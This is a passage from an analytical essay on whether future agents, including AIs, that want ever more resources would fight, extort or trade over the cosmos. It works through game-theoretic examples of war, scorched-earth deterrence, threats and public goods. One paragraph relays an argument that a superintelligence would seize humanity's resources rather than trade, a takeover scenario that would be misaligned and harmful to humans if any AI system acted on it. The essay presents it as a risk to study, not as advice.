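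Agents might also go to war to save on defence. An equal split is worth 0.5 to each side only if guarding it takes no resources. If each side has to spend more than a fifth of its resources on deterrence forever, it has less than 0.4 left to enjoy, and a war that ended the need for weapons would be worth more. Powell cites President Eisenhower, who worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. This motive is strongest when there are only two agents, because a winner with other rivals has to keep defending itself.

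Some prizes, such as Earth, can't be split. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself, because the parties can usually take turns, draw lots or compensate each other with something else. He mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell shows that a lottery with the same odds as the war is always better for both sides, since it destroys nothing. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize, which is also the obstacle for the agents with increasing returns, so Powell treats indivisible prizes as another problem of binding promises.

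So far each agent has had a single will, but Powell also considers a ruling faction that takes its whole country to war to stay in power. Suppose the faction in power always takes 90% of an agent's resources and its domestic rivals get 10%. The present rulers have a 50% chance of keeping power in peacetime and a 90% chance after winning a war. At an equal split, they can expect 0.25 of the whole stock. If they fight a war that their side has an even chance of winning and that destroys 20% of the stock, they can expect 0.33, although the agent as a whole can expect only 0.4 instead of 0.5. The other side would have to give up about 0.66 of the stock to keep them peaceful, but it would rather fight than give up more than 0.6.

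### When technology has stopped improving

Agents that had finished developing their technology would have fewer secrets. Each would know what the best possible weapons could do, and would know that its rivals knew too. They could still hide how many weapons they had built, where they kept them and how badly they wanted more territory. News from a neighbouring galaxy cluster would be millions of years old. Inspections could help, although revealing where the defences are might make them easier to destroy.

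The end of research would also remove the most obvious cause of sudden changes in strength. Once every galaxy was claimed and every design known, an agent could become much stronger only by taking territory, forming alliances or secretly turning more of its matter into weapons. The years just before research ends look more dangerous, because an agent that expects a rival to reach some decisive technology first has the same reason to attack as B did.

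If physics favours whoever strikes first, the incentive for surprise attack will remain however advanced the agents become. Avoiding war then depends on whether they can make binding commitments. Forethought thinks superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible. Agents could then agree to hold lotteries for things they can't divide and commit not to exploit any strength they gain later. But such contracts can't protect an agent whose first contact with a rival is an attack.

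### Burning what an invader wants

An owner that can't defeat an invader may still make the invasion pointless. In his study of fast settlement, Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably take claimed resources, because a civilisation able to turn matter into energy can waste its holdings before an invader gets them. The invader then loses the resources it used in the attack and gains nothing.

The more resources an attack uses up, the less the owner must be able to destroy to deter it. Suppose B holds half the stock, and A can attack with an 80% chance of success, using up resources equal to 2% of the stock. If B burns nothing, A gains an average of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.38 of the stock. B must be able to burn more than 95% of its holding to make attacking worse for A than not attacking. If the attack would use up resources equal to 10% of the stock, that threshold falls to 75%.

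It may be hard to burn that much in time because, as Ord observed about racing colonists, a star's long-term energy is difficult to use up quickly. An owner with a few days' warning might ruin its computers and factories but leave the invader nearly all the mass of its stars. The defence works best for an owner that has already taken its stars apart, or that can see an attack coming thousands of years ahead.

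An owner who threatens to destroy its territory rather than surrender it must also be willing to do so. Suppose A has broken B's defences and offers to leave B a tenth of its territory if B surrenders the rest intact. If B cares only about what it can do with its own resources, it prefers a tenth to nothing and surrenders. A can foresee this, so the threat deters A only if B has made the destruction automatic or is known to be vengeful. But if the destruction is automatic, a false alarm would destroy everything B was trying to protect.

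Sandberg allows one exception, for invaders that want something other than resources. In an earlier example, an agent that hated its neighbour's suffering soldiers gained 50 units of utility if the neighbour's region was destroyed. To such an invader, scorched earth is as good as a partial victory. The same is true for an agent that wants to be rid of a dangerous rival or to own more than anyone else.

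### Threats

An agent that cares about what happens outside its own territory can also be pressured by threats to what it cares about there. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

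Suppose A and B each have 50 units of matter. A values each unit of pleasant minds at 1 and each unit of suffering at −5, wherever they are. B values each unit it keeps at 1 and doesn't care about anyone's suffering. B threatens to use 10 of its units to create suffering unless A hands over 20.

| What happens | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| B makes no threat | 50 | 50 |
| A gives in | 30 | 70 |
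| A refuses and B carries out the threat | 0 | 40 |

If A believes B's threat, A does better by giving in. But B would lose 10 units and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so B has to make A believe that it would act against its own interests. If B were sure that A would refuse no matter what, B would have no reason to make the threat.

The deal over war re-enactments in an earlier section was similar, since A paid B to stop doing something that A hated. But B enjoyed the re-enactments and would have staged them in a universe without A, whereas in this example B would never create suffering if A weren't there to pay. An outsider may find it hard to tell the two cases apart, because an extortionist can pretend to enjoy whatever it threatens to do. Agents willing to pay others to stop doing harm may therefore lead some to take up harmful habits in order to be paid.

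Forethought expects even a small number of executed threats to do a lot of damage by the standards of many moral views. Some views give bad things more weight than good ones. Terrible things may also take far fewer resources to make than equally good ones. And people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

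The next table gives Forethought's judgements about whether trade between groups would lead to a mostly great future, first if threats people carry out use up a small but meaningful share of resources, and then if something prevents such threats.

| How the correct moral view counts value | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| With a ceiling, after subtracting bad from good; bads not much heavier than goods | Likely | Likely |
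| The same, but bads much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
| With a ceiling, counting good and bad separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No ceiling, bads not much heavier | Uncertain | Doubtful |
| No ceiling, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Doubtful |

Threats do the most damage on views that count good and bad separately and put a low ceiling on the good, because a few bad star systems can then cancel most of it. These can also be the views that are easiest to satisfy through trade. If threats ruined just 0.001% of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, 200,000 galaxies would be filled with bad things. With no limit on how much the bad counts, the future would then be worth far less than nothing on these views. On a linear view that weighs good and bad equally, the same threats would remove only about 0.002% of the possible value.

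Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if this requires large sacrifices. But it hasn't studied the problem in depth and isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented these threats, or that such a system would last. There is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

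### Torres and Ćirković on war in space

Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, concluded that spreading through the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely. In a longer article the same year, Torres argued that settlers would evolve into many species with different bodies, cultures, religions and politics and, with no common ruler, would live in constant fear of one another and often fight. The argument borrows from Thomas Hobbes, the 17th-century philosopher who thought that people without a government would be permanently at war. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion that people should regard every second of delay in colonising space as "immensely desirable".

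The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He thinks Torres assumes that our remote descendants will have the motives of biological humans. Aggression and the defence of territory evolved through natural selection, and beings that copy themselves as software would have little use for either. He also argues that our descendants will become just as diverse if they stay on Earth, where their enemies will be much easier to reach. If Torres were right that spacefaring species are bound to fight, people who stayed on Earth would be defenceless against the first aliens to arrive.

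Ćirković argues that interstellar conquest wouldn't be worthwhile. An invading fleet would face long delays and severe supply problems. He expects defenders to have an advantage of several orders of magnitude in scouting, logistics and the concentration of forces. Desperate defenders could also destroy everything in their system except the star. An agent looking for stars could find billions without defenders even if 99% of the galaxy had owners.

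He also dismisses Torres's worry about weapons that could destroy galaxies. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, as much energy as more than 3,000 stars like the Sun would release if their mass were converted entirely into energy. It would also take tens or hundreds of millions of years, which would give the victims plenty of time to prepare.

Fearon's model exposes a gap in Torres's argument. The absence of a ruler explains why nothing prevents a war, but not why the parties would prefer war to a settlement that leaves both better off. Different values and mutual suspicion don't explain it either. Torres would need to show that settlers could gain a lot by striking first, that their relative strength would change suddenly, or that they would hide their strength from one another.

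The reply also has gaps. In the bargaining model, any agent that always wants more has some reason to attack a weaker neighbour, even without inherited aggression. If everyone keeps expanding, the undefended stars will run out, and peace will then depend on how strong the defenders' advantage is. Ćirković makes an exception for an alien civilisation with far better technology. He also considers wars fought to spread a religion or ideology, which scorched earth wouldn't deter, but he thinks they would be rare because missionaries could send their message by radio, using far fewer resources than a fleet would need.

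Even if defence is strong enough to prevent wars, Torres could be partly right about the fear. Neighbours that never fight might still spend much of their resources watching each other for as long as they exist. A long delay would help only if people used the time to agree on rules while they were still close enough to enforce them.

### The dark forest

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, the universe is silent because every civilisation is hiding from the others. Discover's *China's Dark Forest Answer to Star Wars Optimism* gives the two axioms behind this: survival is each civilisation's main motivation, and civilisations keep expanding while the total amount of matter stays the same. According to a passage quoted in *The Dark Forest Hypothesis is absurd*, all intelligent life must therefore struggle against all other intelligent life to survive.

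Under the two axioms, A and B both want more of a stock that never grows. Their interests are opposed, but both prefer a range of divisions to war, so the axioms alone don't imply that they will fight. *Dark Forest Theory*, which formalizes Liu's argument mathematically, also treats the axioms as insufficient on their own.

The axiom about survival makes war less attractive. Suppose an agent gets 0.9 units of utility for surviving, plus a tenth of its share of the stock, and gets nothing if it is destroyed. A war to the death at even odds that destroys 20% of the stock has an expected utility of 0.49, while living in peace with 1% of the stock gives the agent 0.90. If the agent already has half the stock, it would need to be about 97% sure of winning for an attack on a peaceful neighbour to be worthwhile.

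The argument depends on whether a civilisation can destroy another with near certainty and without warning. If it can, the two are like Fearon's gunslingers, and fear of each other can be enough to make both shoot. Other premises in Liu's novel also favour attack. Civilisations can't be sure of each other's intentions, which is a problem of private information, and any of them might suddenly leap ahead in technology, which would be a rapid change in strength. Ordinary neighbours could try to talk, but a civilisation in hiding would have to reveal its location to do so.

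Expansion makes a perfect first strike harder. A civilisation on one planet might die in a single attack, but one that has spread through thousands of galaxies would have plenty of survivors to retaliate. The argument for striking first is therefore much stronger for young civilisations than for the large, settled territories that the second axiom implies. Even in the novel, two enemies reach a settlement after the hero threatens to reveal the invaders' existence to the rest of the universe, which would doom them. The invaders surrender and hand over their technology.

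### Growing the stock or fighting over it

In all these arguments, the stock is fixed. In *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*, Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024) studied two agents that each choose, in every period, either to enlarge a shared stock or to fight over it. Enlarging the stock adds a fixed amount ω. Fighting raises the agent's own share by κ if the other agent isn't fighting too. If both fight, neither the shares nor the stock changes. Each agent's income is its share of the stock, so its utility is linear in resources.

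To find when an agent stops cooperating, let the stock be S and the agent's share be s. Suppose that the other agent is enlarging the stock. If our agent does the same, its income is s(S + 2ω). If it fights, it has a larger share of a smaller stock, and its income is (s + κ)(S + ω). Fighting pays more when

κ(S + ω) > sω.

The same condition applies if the other agent is fighting. The left-hand side grows with S while the right-hand side stays fixed, so the agent prefers to fight once S is large enough.

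Delgado-Vega and Lee proved that growth stops at the same point however much the agents care about the future. Each agent knows that cooperation will end once the stock reaches some size, so neither can reward the other for cooperating just before that. The same reasoning applies to the period before, and so on back to the size at which fighting first becomes the better choice for a single period.

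In this model, slower growth brings conflict sooner. Take two agents with equal shares, a stock that starts at 10.2 and κ = 1/64. If each can add 1 unit per period, they cooperate for 11 periods and the stock reaches 32.2. If each can add only half a unit, they stop cooperating after 6 periods, when the stock is 16.2. Conflict also tends to come sooner when shares are easier to grab.

When shares are unequal, the agent with the smaller share starts fighting first because it gets less of any growth. The agent with the larger share keeps enlarging the stock for a while, even as its own share shrinks. The stock can end up bigger than it would with equal shares, though it grows more slowly.

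Drexler reached a more hopeful conclusion about growth because he considered a single enormous expansion that the agents can agree on beforehand. In this model, growth comes in small steps of fixed size, and each step matters less as the stock gets bigger. Delgado-Vega and Lee found that cooperation can last if the stock instead grows by a large enough percentage each period. It can also last if fighting destroys enough of the stock, because patient agents can then threaten each other with a severe punishment.

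When ω is zero, the stock is fixed, as in the far future, and both agents fight from the start. This "fighting" is mild because their efforts cancel out, so no border moves and nothing is destroyed. The only loss in the basic model is the growth that agents give up by fighting, and here no growth is possible. Permanent conflict of this sort is a stalemate, and how bad it is depends on the resources each agent uses to guard its territory.

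## Trade between agents that always want more

Two agents in a stalemate over their border can still trade across it. Humans and AIs whose utility is linear in resources could both gain from this, because galaxies aren't all alike and agents may differ in what they want, what they do well and what they believe. People sometimes say such trade would be pointless because one side could gain only what the other lost. As the first section showed, that is true if they divide a single resource and care only about their own shares.

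### Near and distant galaxies

Suppose A and B each own 100 near galaxies and 100 distant ones. A is impatient and can use near galaxies sooner than distant ones, so it values each near galaxy at 2 and each distant one at 1. B is patient and values both kinds at 1. A trades all its distant galaxies to B for 75 near ones.

| What happens | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 300 | 200 |
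| A swaps 100 distant galaxies for 75 near ones | 350 | 225 |
| They flip a coin for all 400 galaxies | 300 | 200 |

Both agents gain from the trade, even though each one's utility is linear in the number of galaxies of either kind. Any exchange rate between 50 and 100 near galaxies would have benefited both. Both would rather trade than flip a coin for everything, which linear agents didn't mind doing when there was only one resource.

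To see when linear utilities do have a constant sum, suppose A values near and distant galaxies at a₁ and a₂, and B values them at b₁ and b₂. Multiply A's utility by a positive number α and B's by a positive number β. Moving one near galaxy from B to A then changes the sum of their utilities by αa₁ − βb₁, and moving one distant galaxy changes it by αa₂ − βb₂. The sum stays constant only if both changes are zero, which requires

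a₁/a₂ = b₁/b₂.

So the agents' interests are constant-sum only if they value the two resources in the same ratio. If both think a near galaxy is worth two distant ones, for example, we can count each near galaxy as two units and each distant galaxy as one, which leaves a single resource to divide.

The ratios might differ for many reasons. Forethought mentions groups that want rocky planets to live on, groups that want to preserve beautiful parts of the cosmos, and groups that care more about our solar system than about distant galaxies. The agents can also exchange promises about their behavior. In *Moral Trade* (2015), Toby Ord describes a deal between Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done this for the other's cause alone, but Victoria roughly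 doubles her impact on animal suffering, and Paul thinks the money is well worth a small sacrifice.

Mathematicians who study how to divide land, or a cake, have proved a general version of this result. *On Connected Strongly-Proportional Cake-Cutting* (Jankó, Joó and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a farmer and a coal producer who inherit an estate that is partly fertile and partly barren but good for mining. If each takes the part that suits them, both get more than half of the estate's value by their own measure. The theory assumes that the value of a piece is the sum of the values of its parts, which is what linear utility means for land. If at least two of n agents value the land differently, some division gives every agent more than 1/n of its value by their own measure, even those who agree with each other.

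The gain from trade can disappear if each agent needs its territory in one piece. Jankó and colleagues show that when two agents have equal claims and both value every part of the land, one cut can give both more than half only if they disagree about which point divides the land's value in half. Suppose the land is a line, and A puts 75% of the value in the two outer quarters while B puts 75% in the middle half. Both have the same halfway point, so no single cut gives both more than half. If A can take both ends and B the middle, each gets 75%. Scattered territory would be awkward in space, though, because it has more border to guard.

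Agents may also lie about what they want. Suppose A and B agree to trade at the midpoint between the fewest near galaxies A would accept and the most B would give. If both are honest, A gets 75 near galaxies, as in the table. But if A pretends that a near galaxy is worth only 1.25 distant ones, it seems to need at least 80 near galaxies, and the midpoint rises to 90. A's real gain rises from 50 to 80, and B's falls from 25 to 10. If B also exaggerates, they may find no number that seems to suit both. According to *Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2012), when agents are strategic, no procedure can guarantee each of n agents more than 1/n of the value whenever such a division is possible.

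### Comparative advantage

Agents that want the same resource can gain from trade if they differ in what they are good at making. Suppose A and B each own 12 units of matter, and each wants as many working machines as possible. A machine needs one computer and one cooler. A can make 6 computers or 6 coolers from a unit of matter, while B can make only 1 computer or 3 coolers.

Without trade, A can use half its matter for each part and build 36 machines. B has to use 9 of its 12 units for computers and can build 9 machines. If they trade, B can use all its matter to make 36 coolers, while A makes 54 computers and 18 coolers. Together they then have enough parts for 54 machines instead of 45. If A sends B 12 computers in exchange for 24 coolers, A gets 42 machines and B gets 12.

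A is better than B at making both parts, but its advantage is smaller for coolers, so it gains by leaving most of the cooler production to B. Economists call B's relative strength a comparative advantage. The principle, often called Ricardo's law, explains why a very capable agent might trade with a much less capable one.

Comparative advantage doesn't explain why A, the more capable agent, would leave the other its matter. If A took all 24 units, it could build 72 machines, 30 more than it gets by trading. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay about whether powerful AIs would leave humanity any resources, makes this objection. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage didn't keep horses from being slaughtered once there were cars. European colonists could have traded with Native Americans, but nothing guaranteed that trade would make them richer than taking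 the land. Likewise, humans might be unable to produce anything with Earth's share of sunlight that a superintelligence would value more than the sunlight.

In the example, trade gives A 6 extra machines, which reduces what it would gain by conquering B from 36 to 30. This reduction gives A a reason to keep the peace only if conquest would use up almost as much as A could gain, as it might when defence is already strong. Comparative advantage can therefore make secure borders more profitable for both sides, but it adds little security when one side is far more productive.

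### One use of matter that serves two goals

The same matter can sometimes serve agents with different goals. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a struggle for the future between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would remove the suffering even if most habitats disappeared. If victory is worth 100 to each side, defeat is worth 0 and the odds are even, a fight has an expected value of 50 for each. The two sides could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, and add lifelike robots and simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes this would be worth about 60 to each side.

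Part of that gain depends on diminishing returns, because each side gives up what it cares about least. But robot animals could benefit both sides even if each side's utility were linear in resources. Forethought calls something that serves two value systems at once a "hybrid good", such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which might satisfy both people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom. Industry offers smaller gains of this kind. If A wants computation and B wants warm habitats, waste heat from A's computers could warm B's habitats.

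Suppose agents A and B each own half of a stock of matter of size 1. A unit of matter is worth 1 to an agent if it is used in that agent's favourite way and 0 if it is used in the other's, so each gets 0.5 by working alone. If they instead turn all the matter into a hybrid worth h per unit to each of them, each gets h. Both gain if h is above 0.5. A perfect hybrid, with h = 1, gives each agent as much as if it owned everything, which is twice what it gets alone and the most it can get.

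When holdings are unequal, the smaller owner can gain much more than the larger one. Suppose A owns 90% of the matter, B owns 10%, and the hybrid is worth 0.8 per unit to each. A wouldn't agree to turn everything into the hybrid, since its utility would fall from 0.9 to 0.8. But if they use 40% of the matter for the hybrid and the rest for A's favourite purpose, A gets 0.92, a gain of about 2%, and B gets 0.32, more than triple its original 0.1.

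In general, an agent that owns a fraction s of the matter can multiply its utility by at most 1/s through trade. This limit assumes that the agent could do anything its partners can do and doesn't mind how they use their own matter. An agent that gets access to a skill it lacks, or persuades a neighbour to stop doing something terrible, might gain more. The limit is much higher for members of a large group. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes an agreement that increases value a thousandfold for everyone, but it depends on a good that the whole group values.

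Hybrids become harder to find as agents get better at making exactly what they want. Suppose A wants happy minds and B wants paperclips. A hybrid, such as computers shaped like paperclips, would serve both, but A could probably run more minds on half as much matter if the computers could be any shape. Even when two qualities often go together, the thing with the most of one is rarely the thing with the most of the other. In Forethought's example, people who value pleasure and people who value the satisfaction of preferences can both support better health today. With far more powerful technology, the first group might want undifferentiated bliss, in which there are few preferences left to satisfy.

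In a simple model, whether two agents gain by compromising on a design depends on how demanding they are. Let t measure how a unit of matter is used, from 0 for A's ideal to 1 for B's. If A's value is 1 − t² and B's is 1 − (1 − t)², a design halfway between their ideals is worth 0.75 to each, compared with the 0.5 each gets by working alone. Now suppose each agent's value drops to zero once the design is 0.6 away from its ideal, so that A's value is 1 − (t/0.6)² up to that point. The halfway design is then worth only 0.31 to each, so both do better working alone.

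MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, doubt that linear agents would gain much from trade, because if each view's most efficient use of matter is very specific, a compromise probably won't do much better than letting each side use its own resources.

Agents with similar views may have even less to offer each other. In one of their examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob can't worship both gods in a single act, so each may gain more from a deal with Claudia. In the terms of the earlier example, Annie and Bob may value all resources in the same ratio but want them for incompatible purposes, which would make dividing resources between them constant-sum.

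Agents that want very different things sometimes don't need a hybrid. Suppose A wants to turn as much mass as possible into computers, while B wants as many untouched, lifeless planets as possible. The Sun contains more than 99.8% of the solar system's mass. If A takes the stars and B takes the planets, each gets almost everything it wants, however demanding it is about how to use its own part. The doubt about hybrids is strongest for agents that would both take the same star apart.

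### Bets between agents with different beliefs

Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that a distant cluster is free of aliens, and B thinks the chance is 30%. They bet 10 galaxies at even odds, with A winning if the cluster is free. Each expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 galaxies. When they learn the answer, one gains 10 galaxies and the other loses 10.

The first section's result about gambles assumed that both agents agreed on the odds. If they disagree, each can expect, by its own beliefs, to gain from a bet that only transfers galaxies between them. But with a single probability for both, the expected gains and losses cancel out. If the true probability is 60%, for instance, A gains 2 galaxies on average and B loses 2.

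This kind of trade is also dangerous for linear agents. The expected gain grows in proportion to the stake, so A and B would each want to bet everything they own, and one would end up with nothing. In an earlier section, agents preferred winner-takes-all to keeping what they had only if they had increasing returns. A disagreement about the facts can lead agents without increasing returns to prefer it too.

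Such disagreements may become rare. Tomasik points out that other people's beliefs are evidence about the world, so B should revise its estimate when it learns that a well-informed A is eager to bet. Forethought expects superintelligent advice to reduce disagreement among investors, which would weaken one of their reasons to trade. Even if A and B kept disagreeing, the winner would need a way to collect from the loser, who might be millions of light years away when the result became known.

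### When every trade has been made

The model of finished technology in the first section includes an argument that trade must eventually run out. The agents begin with a pool of possible exchanges. Some would benefit everyone, some would only move resources around, and some, such as war, would do more harm than good. The agents make the beneficial exchanges by building a shared computer as large as is useful, specialising in what they do best, and signing contracts for whatever they will need until the universe runs down. After that, only transfers and harmful options remain, which looks like the zero-sum future that Richard predicted.

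The argument is right that new trades would run out if the agents found all of them and nothing else changed. After the swap in the first table, A has 175 near galaxies and no distant ones. It would like B's last 25 near galaxies but has nothing to offer that B values more, so no further exchange of galaxies can help both.

However, if something reversed the swap, A would lose 50 units of utility and B would lose 25. So the situation isn't zero-sum even after the agents have made all the good trades. They have reached a Pareto-efficient outcome, which they could still leave by fighting or breaking their agreements.

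How easily they could lose their gains depends on the type of trade. After swapping galaxies, A and B don't need to cooperate any further to benefit. But in the machine example, they have to keep sending each other parts as the old ones wear out. If they stopped, A would fall from 42 machines to 36 and B from 12 to 9, with further losses while they rebuilt their factories.

Because A and B depend on each other, both have a reason to keep trading, but they also have something to argue about. A could threaten to stop sending computers unless B accepted 10 machines instead of 12, which would still leave B better off than it would be without trade. B could make a similar threat. They could argue forever about how to divide the 9 extra machines, though neither would gain if the argument ended the trade. Someone who saw only the argument might mistake the relationship for a zero-sum one.

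Distance makes standing arrangements harder to maintain. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a region 110 million light years across. Delegates from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to get back. Tomasik allows a trillion years before expansion separates the regions, enough for 10,000 rounds of talks. Ord calculated that clusters would become isolated in 150 billion years, which would leave time for fewer than 1,400 rounds, even ignoring the growing distances.

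The congress would also struggle to check whether factions in distant galaxies kept their promises, since those factions could destroy its inspectors. Tomasik suggests giving every galaxy a balanced mix of factions, so that they could watch one another and make most of their compromises locally. Alternatively, the factions could agree on a single compromise before launching any probes and send it everywhere. No faction could then cheat by settling more than its share. But sending the same mixture everywhere would lose some of the gains from specialising territories, such as those from giving the near galaxies to the impatient agent.

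Tomasik also doubts that complex minds can keep the same goals for billions of years. If A became patient after the swap and B became impatient, they would have a reason to trade again. New information could also give them a reason, unless their original contracts had covered every possibility. So new trades can arise after the earlier ones are complete, but changing values could also lead agents to abandon contracts that still benefit their partners.

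Agents might not make every beneficial trade. Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal by Ord that charities on opposite sides of the gun-control or abortion debates divert some of their opposing spending to a cause both support. Tomasik hadn't heard of any organisation that did this. Perhaps each side thinks its own spending is more effective and won't accept a one-to-one exchange, or perhaps donors want to show which side they are on. People can also become less willing to compromise when someone offers them money to give up something they consider sacred, although they may accept another sacred value in return.

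### Which gains would survive

Finished technology would remove much of the gain from comparative advantage. If B can copy A's methods, it can also make 6 computers or 6 coolers from a unit of matter. Each agent can then build 36 machines alone, and the two can build only 72 by trading, so trade adds nothing. Before the technology is finished, or while one side refuses to share it, the gain could still be large.

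Some differences in productivity might persist, because an agent might refuse to create the kind of mind that is best at a certain job, or might own a region with unusual natural resources. But moving finished goods between galaxies takes energy and time, so trading them would be worthwhile only if the difference in productivity were large enough to make up for that. Designs and the results of computations would be much easier to send. Once everyone has the best designs, only results that took a lot of computation would still be worth sending, and the expansion of the universe would eventually make it impossible to send even those between clusters.

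Agents can still value things differently after they learn the same facts. A and B can know everything about a galaxy and still disagree about how much it matters that they can reach it soon. This disagreement gives them the most reason to trade before they settle the galaxies, since A has less reason to prefer near galaxies once it has reached both near and distant ones. A preference for rocky planets or beautiful regions could last as long as the planets or regions do. Agents might also keep sharing risks that no technology could remove.

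Hybrids don't depend on ignorance either. Agents with better technology may become too demanding to want them, but the technology could also help agents find them. Forethought expects vast numbers of superintelligent delegates to search for deals that benefit everyone, using very few resources compared with the gains. They might discover a use of matter that satisfies two value systems that seem incompatible today, but only if one exists.

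Two linear agents with equal holdings and the same technology could therefore still gain by dividing resources by type or finding a hybrid that serves both well. But if neither minds what the other does, neither can more than double its utility. Larger gains would have to come from things that many agents value at once, such as shared knowledge, protection from disasters that cross borders, or a common goal.

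## Goods that many agents value at once

If A gives B a galaxy, A no longer has it, but if A sends B a mathematical proof, both have it. Economists call a good nonrival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and nonexcludable if nobody can exclude others at a reasonable cost. Typical public goods have both properties. In *The Free Rider Problem*, Cullity gives street lighting, lighthouses and national defence as standard examples.

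A unit of matter spent on a public good adds to the utility of everyone who values that good. The total gain therefore grows with the number of such agents, even though the amount of matter stays the same. So linear agents who value a public good need not be in a constant-sum game.

Suppose ten agents each own a tenth of a stock of resources, and all need the result of a computation that uses up 1% of the total. If each runs it separately, they use up 10% of the stock, but if one runs it and shares the result, they use up only 1%. Knowledge is often excludable, because its owner can keep it secret until someone pays, so agents can sometimes cover the cost of producing it by selling it. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, imagines civilisations of mathematicians who care only about new and interesting discoveries, wherever anyone makes them.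 Each discovery benefits all of them, and repeating it elsewhere adds nothing. Outsiders would struggle to help these civilisations, though, because the mathematicians would probably discover for themselves anything an outsider could offer.

Protection against a disaster that crosses borders, such as vacuum decay, is harder to sell because it covers everyone in its range. Suppose 100 agents each own 1% of the stock, there is a 10% chance that a disaster will destroy everything, and a system that uses up 1% of the stock would prevent it. An agent that built the system alone would use up everything it owned to avoid a 10% chance of losing it. If all 100 contribute equally, each gives up 0.01% of the stock for an expected gain of about 0.1%. An agent would build the system alone only if it owned more than a tenth of the stock.

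### Moral public goods

The agents in that example want protection for their own territory. People may also want something to exist for its own sake, such as a world without extreme poverty, even if they never see it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called such things "moral public goods" in a post of that title, though Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman.

Christiano imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares a million times less about any one peasant's welfare than about their own. Everyone's welfare is logarithmic in income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. A noble therefore values giving a dollar away only 1% as much as keeping it. But if all thousand nobles give a dollar, each values the combined result ten times as much as the dollar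 they gave up. So every noble refuses to donate but supports a tax on all nobles. If the tax applied to everyone's income and the revenue were shared equally, the nobles would most prefer a rate of about 45%, and the highest rate they would prefer to no tax is about 90%.

A commenter doubts that real donors are like these nobles. The commenter argues that if people really wanted extreme poverty to end, they would try harder to coordinate, so perhaps donors give to be seen as good, if only by themselves. Christiano thinks small donations make more sense as contributions to a joint project, like chipping in for a local park.

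In Forethought's simplest example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person values their own private projects, such as simulations of themselves, a thousand times as much as a shared good, such as civilisations of happy people. Nobody values anyone else's private projects. If everyone switches to the shared good, each person benefits from a million galaxies instead of one. They value what each galaxy produces a thousandth as much as before, so they end up a thousand times better off. Trade between two equal owners could make each at most twice as well off.

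### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought's fuller model has 10 billion people and a total wealth of $100 trillion. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^-12)g,

where x is the money they spend on basics, such as food and shelter, y is the money they spend on private projects and g is the total that everyone spends on the shared good. People value a dollar of their own private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good.

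Suppose one ruler owns everything. Once the ruler has spent x dollars on basics, an extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to the ruler's utility, which falls to 0.025 when x is 400. After that, an extra dollar adds more utility when spent on private projects than on basics, and it always adds more there than when spent on the shared good. So the ruler spends $400 on basics, the rest on private projects and nothing on the shared good.

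Now suppose each of the 10 billion people owns $10,000 and they don't coordinate. Each faces the same choice as the ruler, so each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects. Together they spend $4 trillion on basics and $96 trillion on private projects.

If they agree that everyone will contribute equally, each dollar a person gives up adds $10 billion to the shared good. That raises the person's utility by 10^10 × 5 × 10^-12 = 0.05, twice as much as a dollar spent on private projects, so nobody spends money on private projects. Each person spends $100 on basics, the point at which 1/(2√x) falls to 0.05, and gives the remaining $9,900 to the shared good.

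| Who owns the wealth | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's utility from 20 + 240 = 260 to 10 + 495 = 505. Without an agreement, each person would need $19,800 instead of $10,000 to be as well off. Spending changes greatly, but each person's gain is much smaller than the thousandfold gain in the simple example, because 10 billion people is only twice the number needed.

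The shared good gets funding only if the number of people who coordinate, times 5 × 10^-12, is more than 0.025, which takes more than 5 billion people. With perfect coordination, the owners of the $100 trillion spend nothing on the shared good if there are slightly fewer than 5 billion of them, and about $98 trillion if there are slightly more.

Once a group is past the threshold, it hardly matters how altruistic its members are. If the 10 billion people cared ten times as much about the shared good, their spending on it would rise only from $99 trillion to $99.99 trillion. Forethought concludes that the content of people's shared goals may matter more than how strongly they hold them. It thinks people might plausibly value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and that a ratio of a few billion is somewhat plausible.

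### The free-rider problem

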